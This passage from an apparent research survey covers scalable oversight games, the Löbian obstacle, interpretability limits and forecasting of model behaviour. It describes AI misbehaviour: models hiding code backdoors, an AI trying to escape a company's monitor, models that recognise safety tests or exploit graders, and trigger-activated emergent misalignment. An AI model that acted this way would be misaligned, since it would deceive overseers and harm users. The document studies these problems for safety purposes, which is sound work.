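- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its original tests but gives a wrong output for one secret input. The Guard has to say whether the program contains anything suspicious.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the monitor that is trying to stop it. Another model narrates the results and decides after five rounds whether the AI got out.

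The team used 14 models available in early 2025, though not every model played every game. They matched Guards and Houdinis of different strengths and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

The benefit of greater general ability varied by game. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis hardly improved. In Mafia, both sides improved, but the Guards improved faster. Backdoor Code was the worrying case, because the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did. The more capable Houdinis wrote working backdoors more often but hid them no better.

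Engels and colleagues also asked whether oversight could proceed in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Suppose, for example, that a game favours the overseer by 600 rating points when both sides are equally able, and that each point of general ability adds one point in the game. An overseer facing a system 1,000 points more able is then 400 points behind, and its chance of success is 1/11, or 9%. If oversight proceeds in five stages of 200 points, the overseer at each stage is 400 points ahead and has a 10/11 chance of success. The chance that all five stages succeed is (10/11)⁵, or 62%. But if the game favours the system being overseen when both sides are equally able, adding stages lowers the overall chance of success.

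From the curves they fitted to their results, the team estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points abler than the first overseer, if designers chose the best number of stages:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American regulators want fewer than one fatal aircraft accident per 100,000 flying hours.

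These figures are rough. The general ratings of the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap depend on the fitted lines holding beyond the range the team tested. The models were deceptive only because they were instructed to be, and Engels and colleagues admit that many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Later models may also perform differently in both roles.

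Still, the results suggest that checking an answer is not always much easier than finding one. The Guard in these games never receives anything like a factorisation, which it could verify whatever the Houdini's rating. A program without a backdoor doesn't come with a short proof that it has none. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees. It is not yet known how many important tasks can be overseen this way.

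### Trusting a successor

Oversight in stages assumes that a system that has passed inspection will reliably inspect the next one. An AI system that designs its own successor faces a similar problem. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, it has to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares asked how a system could reason reliably about a successor far more intelligent than itself. A smaller version of the problem occurs within a single mind. A chess program that spends another minute thinking has to assume that its further thoughts will be about winning, although it can't yet know what they will be.

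Researchers at MIRI first studied this with imaginary agents that act only on proof, and they ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of rules for proving statements, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □X mean "T proves X". Löb's theorem says:

If T proves (□X → X), then T proves X.

The statement in brackets means "if T proves X, then X is true". T can prove this only for those X that it already proves, even though the statement means only that T's proofs can be relied on. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". If X is 0 = 1, then (□X → X) amounts to saying that T is consistent, so Gödel's result that T can't prove its own consistency follows as a special case.

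Suppose an agent A takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build a cleverer agent B that follows the same rule.

1. A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can't work out which actions B will take, because B is cleverer. It knows only that B will take an action b if B has proved in T that b is safe.
3. So A needs to move from "T proves that b is safe" to "b is safe", for every action b that B might take.
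4. By Löb's theorem, T allows this step only if T already proves that b is safe.
5. A would therefore have to establish the safety of every such action itself, which is the work it wanted to leave to B.

This is odd, because B follows exactly the same rule as A, and A is willing to act on its own proofs. Researchers call this problem the Löbian obstacle. It also affects theories unrelated to building machines. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that most standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when applied to agents that can reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

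One way round the obstacle is to give A stronger rules than B. If A's rules include the assumption that everything T proves is true, A can approve a successor that uses T. But B, which uses T itself, can't approve another successor that uses T, so each generation has to reason with weaker rules than the last. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes more elaborate constructions in which each agent in an endless series can justify the next without their powers of proof ever falling below a chosen level. It also discusses designs in which the successor can prove theorems but not act.

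Like the supervisor discussed earlier, A could also demand a proof of safety for each of B's actions, so that it doesn't need to trust B at all. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes something similar for self-modifying programs, where each modification would have to come with a proof.

An agent can also stop requiring proof. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their way of making decisions. But trust without good reasons can also cause problems. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes agents that put a task off forever because each one trusts that a later version of itself will do it.

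Human designers rely mostly on tests and don't act only on proof, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from trusting a system smarter than they are. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each update an AI system proposes for itself. They prove, with an argument like Turing's, that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, though a cautious gate could still reject every bad update.

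Their more practical result concerns gates that run a limited set of tests. Such a gate can reliably identify updates that raise the test score, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score and lower the system's true performance. Suppose a system can do hundreds of kinds of task and the tests cover only some of them. Each update teaches it one tested task and makes it forget two untested ones. After 20 updates, its score has risen by 20, but it can do 20 fewer kinds of task than when it started. The gate has applied its rule correctly every time, and designers who look only at the score would see steady progress.

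## Can trained neural networks be understood, or only used?

Designers can only partly see why a network gives the answers it does, which makes them depend more on test scores. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes interpreting networks with billions of weights as an unsolved problem. Some researchers expect this ignorance to pass, as people's ignorance of fire and stars did. Others suspect that a large network has no explanation short enough for a person to follow, and a few deny that anyone is ignorant of how networks work.

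### Building without understanding

In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), written when few people expected much of neural networks, Yudkowsky attacked the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence. The essay opens with a conversation in which another man admires neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes the networks work.

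He then lists five plans for building a mind without understanding minds:

- buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- load a program with a huge number of common-sense facts
- scan a human brain and copy its parts
- evolve an AI, as natural selection evolved people

He granted that copying a brain or repeating evolution would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He objected that such plans let people hope for AI without saying how it would think, and that nobody who followed them could predict a good result. He compared their supporters to alchemists, who memorised procedures for using acid but didn't look for the chemistry behind them. He also accused them of the mind projection fallacy, because they took their own failure to understand intelligence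 as evidence that it can't be understood.

Within fifteen years, something close to the supercomputer plan had produced language models. Critics think this refutes the essay, since engineers now routinely build working networks they don't understand. Defenders reply that Yudkowsky never predicted failure. On their reading, he said only that resemblance to the brain was no reason to expect success, and that success without understanding would be bad for safety. Some also distinguish running a fixed algorithm on a faster machine, which he doubted, from training, which finds new algorithms no person wrote.

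The defenders are right about Yudkowsky's wording, but the critics have a point about his emphasis. He named two plans that would eventually work, and running neural networks on a supercomputer wasn't one of them. A reader in 2008 would have thought that approach unlikely to work. But his argument about ignorance doesn't depend on that approach failing. Networks work because training finds useful structure in the data, and they would work just as well if somebody understood that structure. Nor can anyone tell from their success so far whether the next network will do what its designers want.

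The economist Robin Hanson had taken a different view the day before. In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson (2008) called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. He thought an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know. Language models partly support his view because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, but they receive that writing as fairly raw data.

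In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson added that some systems are just "a mass of details", which people can master only by mastering the details. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time. This distinction resembles the one between claims (3) and (4). Hanson's remark also raises the possibility that people could know every detail of a system and still have no short account of it.

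### Four reasons for optimism

Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argued that people probably can understand intelligence. They gave four reasons in *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They start with the poor record of people who declared something beyond understanding, as the vitalists did with life. This argument generalizes from past successes and, like Yudkowsky's earlier appeal to history, counts only solved mysteries. The record is also less one-sided than it looks, because Turing proved that no method solves the halting problem. So it mainly counts against people who, like the vitalists, argue only from past failures to explain something, and this includes most people who say that intelligence can't be understood.

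Yudkowsky and Soares also ask the reader to imagine claiming that scientists a million years from now will know little more about intelligence than people knew in 2025. That claim does sound arrogant, but designers with a release date have far less time, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that solving a mystery sometimes takes hundreds of years.

Their next reason is that intelligence shows regularities. Long before anyone knew chemistry, people could see that fire burned in much the same way in many places, which suggested a common cause. Intelligence, they argue, is more like fire than like last week's winning lottery numbers, which have no such pattern to discover. Bees' brains are specialised for hives and can't build dams, but roughly the same human brain that once chipped handaxes later invented nuclear reactors.

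Something can be repeated exactly and still have no short explanation. Every copy of a telephone directory lists the same numbers in the same order, but there is no short way to state them. The range of human abilities is better evidence for a short explanation, because a list of solutions wouldn't have helped anybody design the first reactor. That range suggests that brains use some general method, but it doesn't show how much inherited detail the method needs.

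Yudkowsky and Soares also point to gaps in our knowledge of the brain that should be possible to fill. Neuroscientists can describe single neurons, and anybody can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but people know little about how these two levels connect. Your mother can predict your behaviour better than the best formal model of a brain can, so the brain must have some structure that a person can know without simulating every neuron. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests that a stable calculation produces it.

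The example of the mother is weaker evidence than it seems, because she has the same kind of brain as you and can imagine what she would do in your place. That is closer to running a copy than to having an explanation. Nobody has this advantage with a trained network. The repeated joke does show that the process is stable, but a network is also stable when it runs twice with the same seed and order of arithmetic, and that doesn't explain how it works.

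Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the progress researchers have already made, for example on what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. One answer, called minimum message length, compares the total length of messages that first state a hypothesis and then use it to state the data. "My neighbour is a witch, and she did it" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, and it takes fewer words to state. But a witch could have caused any result, so the message still has to list every measurement in full. Maxwell's equations take longer to state but make that list much shorter.

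Roughly, the Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the hypothesis's predictions. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits shorter therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight. No program can calculate the prior exactly, and although it applies to reasoning in general, it doesn't describe how a particular brain or network arrives at its guesses.

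Their other example of progress is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers understood every part of it because they had written the code by hand. Deep Blue shows that a machine can outperform people at a difficult task and still be intelligible. But chess is a narrow task, and nobody has written a program by hand that can do what a language model does.

### One burning log

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that understanding has limits. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to predict which fragment of a burning log becomes the first ember to float off to the west. But people did learn what fire is, why it happens and how to control it, even though an ancient philosopher who saw that no two logs burn alike might have concluded that nobody would ever fully understand fire.

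Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that there may be no short, complete description of how ChatGPT works, because the machinery behind one kind of behaviour could be in a thousand places in the network. Scientists might still find it hard to understand after decades of study. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would show only that one particular mind is messy, and they don't think intelligence has to be messy. They conclude that scaling something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea.

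The comparison with fire is less reassuring for designers, who are responsible for a particular network. Chemistry helps firefighters with every fire because all wood burns in much the same way. A general science of intelligence would help designers with their own network only to the extent that the network's behaviour follows from general principles rather than from details that training happened to produce.

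### What training leaves open

One of those details is the network's goal. Suppose designers train a network to pick the largest of four numbers, but the largest number comes last in every training example. "Pick the largest" and "pick the last" then give the same outputs. The training procedure measures only the error, which is zero for both rules, so the examples can't determine which rule the network learns. The rules give different outputs only when the largest number isn't last. Given 9, 3, 5, 2, for example, the first rule picks 9 and the second picks 2.

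Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. If designers reward an agent whenever human graders approve of its answers, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to help the user or to win the graders' approval, as long as the graders judge correctly. An agent that has learned not to steal and one that has learned not to get caught will have identical records if somebody was always watching. Designers can add examples that distinguish two goals, but only after they have thought of both.

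Thinking of every possible goal may be difficult. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and points out that they often rely on concepts people don't find obvious. Training the same way again may also give a different result. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) notes that networks with similar training and performance can have significantly different weights.

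A network's weights determine which rule it follows. If designers could read the rule from the weights, they wouldn't have to rely on luck to test 9, 3, 5, 2.

### Whether people already understand networks

Some cognitive scientists reject the premise that networks are black boxes. *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that people know how networks work because they designed and built them. They know a network's structure, its purpose and the function they want it to approximate. Guest and her colleagues call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to claim otherwise, because making AI mysterious helps to sell it. They add that all computational systems, from pendulums to databases, behave in ways people can't predict or control.

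Networks aren't mysterious in themselves, which is claim (2), but knowing a network's design isn't enough to know what it has learned. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls it the "Re-description Fallacy" when someone answers a question about causes by redescribing what the network does, for example as matrix multiplication. A network that picks the largest number in a list and one that picks the last number both multiply matrices, so that description can't explain the difference between them.

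### Tracing an answer

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tried to find out why a model gives a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released five months earlier.

One obstacle was that a single neuron, or unit of the network, often does several unrelated jobs. The team therefore trained a "replacement model" that imitates the original's neurons using 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For each prompt, the team drew a graph of how the active features affected one another and the answer. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, presents the method.

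When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have memorised this from a similar sentence, or it might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The graph showed a two-step route alongside a shortcut. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas in the original model and activated the ones for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

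The team also had the model write a rhyming couplet that began with a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began that line, and changing them at that point changed how the line ended. Making the same change at other tokens had no effect. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

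These results have experimental support, because the researchers predicted what a change inside the model would do and then made the change. But they chose their examples from the cases where the method worked. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, so each graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret. The graphs also don't explain how the model moves information between tokens, which they take as given. Anthropic says in a summary of the work that the analysis currently takes a few hours.

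Google DeepMind's interpretability team became less hopeful about sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activity into features. In March 2025 the team reported that they had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it gave them lower priority. Later that year the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards specific safety problems on which it could measure progress.

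The two findings are compatible, although a commenter on the LessWrong post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* summed up the contrast between them as "DeepMind says boo SAEs, now Anthropic says yay SAEs!" A tool can reveal real steps inside a model and still be poor at detecting harmful requests.

### Words the model doesn't write

In July 2026 Anthropic announced another method, the Jacobian lens, in *A global workspace in language models*. It gives researchers a list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it produces them.

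The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how it works. At each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer reads and updates. The researchers calculate how a small change in h at one layer would change the list at the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

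J = average of ∂h(final layer)/∂h(this layer)

Multiplying h by J estimates h's usual effect on the final layer, and the model's last step converts this into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts separates what h generally inclines the model to write from what the model happens to write in one context.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers suppressed the representations the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. They compare these representations to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

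The lens may help when people are unsure what a model's goals are. The team found the words "reward" and "bias" in a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of automatic graders, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. During some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing the representations of these words sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the test would otherwise have missed.

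But the researchers already knew what was wrong with the two misaligned models. If nobody suspected a model's goal, somebody would have to notice the important words and interpret them correctly. The basic lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is some evidence that the method works on other models but doesn't test the larger claims.

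### Measuring understanding

A convincing explanation of a network may leave out most of what matters. Gross and colleagues proposed a way to measure how well people understand a network. If you know how it works, you should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less effort than trying every input.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks answered correctly on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The researchers found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 25 gets nearly 500 times as much as 20.

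Running a network on every possible input proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average of its inputs. Roughly speaking, if it gives the right answer for (10, 10, 40, 5), (20, 20, 40, 5) and a few similar cases, it must also give the right answer for (10, 20, 40, 5). The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs also use the way attention increases with the size of a number, and assume the worst case for whatever the explanation of the network leaves out.

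| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention grows | 70.2% | 2 million |

Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers one would still need to describe a network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation is correct. With no explanation, the figure is about a billion, because the network gives 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The explanation behind the 70.2% guarantee reduces this to about 8,000, but each network has only 8,320 weights, so the explanation is hardly shorter than the network itself.

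Better explanations did give better guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The shortest proofs were limited partly by what the team calls structureless noise, the many small irregularities in the weights that do little harm in practice because they partly cancel out. For example, a hundred independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10, but they could add up to 100, and a proof has to allow for that unless it can show why the errors cancel.

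The problem gets worse when errors pass through several multiplications. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a network can lack a short, complete explanation even when people know the main thing it does. They found this difficulty in single-layer networks. They suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of strict proofs.

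### The cost of finding an explanation

Gross and colleagues worked out the explanation for their small networks themselves. For a network with billions of weights, researchers would want a program to search for one. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard this search is when the program looks for circuits, which are sets of neurons within a network. A circuit is sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all the other neurons are off, and a small sufficient circuit could be the basis of a short explanation.

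Like verifying a ReLU network, finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even for a single input. The problem is harder if the circuit must match the network on every input, because then even checking a proposed circuit is hard. It remains hard for networks with few layers. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size.

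A circuit can match a network on the test data but not elsewhere, which researchers call an interpretability illusion. These illusions may arise because explaining a network's behavior on one input is different from explaining it on all inputs. That difference could also lead designers to trust an explanation where it fails.

A less ambitious search is easy. You can switch off neurons one at a time until the output changes, then switch the last one back on. The remaining circuit gives the original output and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. With 300 neurons, this takes at most 300 steps. The circuit may include many neurons that contribute nothing, so it may not be the shortest explanation, but it can still be useful. It is also easy to find all the neurons that respond strongly to one given set of inputs and not to another.

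As with verification, these results are about the worst case. Real networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They don't want their results to stop people from trying, and researchers are still looking for approximate methods that need less computation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method whose computation grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the network.

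Researchers can also find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), and more than one may be right. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and needs only one, switching off either copy alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters. This mistake would be much harder to avoid if the machinery were in a thousand places, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine.

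### Intelligence, mechanism and behaviour

Understanding AI can mean understanding intelligence in general, the mechanism of one network, or the behaviour of one network. Knowing one of these doesn't guarantee knowing the others. Deep Blue's programmers knew its mechanism but usually couldn't tell what it would play without running it. Someone who runs all 16.8 million inputs through one of the small transformers knows everything it does, but may have no idea how it does it. A mature science of intelligence might explain why networks learn to pursue goals without revealing which goal a particular network has learned.

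Yudkowsky and Soares's case for optimism is mainly about intelligence in general. Research on networks doesn't refute it, but none of their four reasons helps estimate how long such a science would take to develop.

Designers' ignorance of how a particular network works may be temporary, since they have all its weights and their methods for interpreting them are improving. But each new network has new weights to interpret. If a company releases networks faster than researchers can study them, its latest network will always be one it doesn't yet understand, even if researchers eventually understand every network.

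To find out whether an agent wants to help its users or only to win their approval, designers may need to understand only the part of its mechanism that makes this difference. The Jacobian lens is promising because it might find such a part without explaining the rest, but nobody can yet use it to show that a network has no hidden goal. For now, designers learn most of what they know about a network by studying its behaviour without looking inside it.

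## How well do developers predict what their systems will do?

Claim (4) was that designers can know a given fact about their system before they must decide what to do with it. Developers have made enough predictions about their systems, and had enough surprises, to give some idea of how often this is true, though no theorem settles it. Their best predictions are about averages.

### Predicting the loss

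While a language model trains, its developers track its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, its loss on that token is 1 bit. If it gives the token a probability of 1/8, or 1/2³, the loss is 3 bits. Developers average this over a very large number of tokens, usually from text they kept out of the training data.

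The average falls in a regular way as developers spend more computation on training. A common form of this scaling law is

L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

where L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. Developers find the constants a, b and c by training a series of small models and fitting the curve to their losses. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation they used, since many texts could have continued in more than one way. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published an influential version of the law in 2020, left out c and found that b was about 0.05. Ten times as much computation then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

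The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Shortly after training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a body of computer code kept out of its training data. The researchers fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI published the forecast when it already knew the outcome, and companies have little reason to advertise forecasts that failed. But other researchers have found many times that loss follows such a curve, and even critics of scaling laws accept that it improves reliably.

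Developers can predict the loss partly because it is an average over so many tokens. Like the pressure of a gas, it leaves out nearly all of the detail. People who use a model mostly care about the detail, such as whether it can find the error in a contract or will refuse to help with a poison.

### Predicting scores on tasks

Developers would like to predict a model's score on a particular task from its loss. In the best case, the score follows a simple curve such as y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is a measure derived from the loss and a, b and c are again constants fitted to small models. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often this works on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Eighteen, or 39%, followed the expected trend. On the other 28, the scores got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to use,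 or showed no trend at all.

A model's score can jump suddenly even if nothing inside the model changes suddenly. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time will solve the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 99% it will succeed 90% of the time. Someone who tracks only final scores as models grow will see almost no progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step separately can sometimes reveal the trend earlier, but Lourie and colleagues note that some jumps remain whatever the measure.

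They also found that trends depend on choices that look unimportant. Researchers compare two sets of training data by measuring the loss on a third set of text, and changing that third set could reverse which training data seemed better. The team could compare results from two separate studies for ten tasks, and three of those tasks showed different trends. On a test of common sense, for example, scores went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, where the researchers formatted the questions differently and offered a different number of answer choices.

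The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general success rate for such forecasts. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better methods may improve it. Developers can also check whether performance on a task has followed a smooth trend so far before they extrapolate from it. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems fairly well. Its report on GPT-4 also describes a task on which larger models had done progressively worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a developer extrapolating from the earlier models would have got the direction wrong.

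### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Task scores measure what a model can do, not how it will behave. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that a small amount of extra training could change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to the training examples.

The researchers used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious advice on everyday questions and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The version published in *Nature*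 in 2026 reports rates of up to about 50% in some models.

Owain Evans, who led the group, has said that before publishing they tested whether specialists would have predicted the results. They gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the change did not occur when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause it. The original examples fit both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms its users", while the educational examples fit only "write insecure code". The lists of numbers in the previous section were ambiguous in the same way, since they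 fit both "pick the largest" and "pick the last".

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain trigger. That model gave its malicious answers only when the trigger was present. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Other researchers soon got the same effect from other data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists examples including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It also cites work from 2025 in which models became broadly misaligned when they learned to exploit flaws in how developers rewarded them, including in the kind of training companies use for real products. That finding matters more for developers because they all reward models by imperfect standards, while few would train a model on deliberately insecure code.

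Researchers now know the effect well enough to produce it on purpose as a step in other experiments. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the open model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Claim (4) has thus changed from false to true for this effect. Developers had no good reason to expect such a result in 2024, but those who train on similar data in 2026 have no excuse for not testing for it.

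Knowing that an effect exists is not enough to predict its size and shape. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made some progress on this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* Before any narrow training, they recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question. From those recordings, they could partly predict how well aligned the model's answer to each question would be after the training. But somebody had to know about the effect and choose the questions before these predictions were possible.

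### What clean tests can establish

Since developers can't reliably derive a model's behaviour from how they trained it, they test the finished model. If they run n independent tests and the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the failure rate were higher than 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. When n tests produce no failures, statisticians therefore use 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which they call the rule of three.

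After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system 100 million times a day, the tests are consistent with as many as 30,000 failures a day, though there may be far fewer, or none. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developers would need 300 million tests without a failure.

A Bayesian who first treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely arrives at almost the same bound. After 10,000 clean tests, her average estimate of the rate is about 1 in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 failures a day. Developers who have good reasons to expect a lower rate can start from a more favourable assumption, but much of their confidence then comes from those reasons rather than the tests.

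The rule also requires the tests to be independent. If a team makes 10,000 tests by rewording 100 questions, and the model tends to answer every version of a question the same way, the tests may provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones. The bound is then about 3%, or 3 million failures a day.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three treats each test as a pass or a fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same tests by measuring how close each one came to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone sent the same request another thousand times, because a program picks each token partly at random. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer,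 they can calculate this without waiting for the answer to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each of the answer's tokens. For a more general behaviour, they have to sample many answers to the same query and count how many show it.

Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger number of queries will usually include a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that the worst query gets worse in a regular way. In an invented example, it might go like this:

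| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the number of zeros halves. Testers who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. But if they calculated the elicitation probabilities, they could see the pattern in the first two rows and forecast the other two. Jones and colleagues plot −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of queries, which turns the pattern into a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

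The team tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes and models, that figure was 72%.

Some forecasts were very far off. The average error over all combinations was 1.7 powers of ten. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. But most of these probabilities were tiny, so a forecast could miss by that much and still correctly indicate that the risk was low. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries and not just the worst ones.

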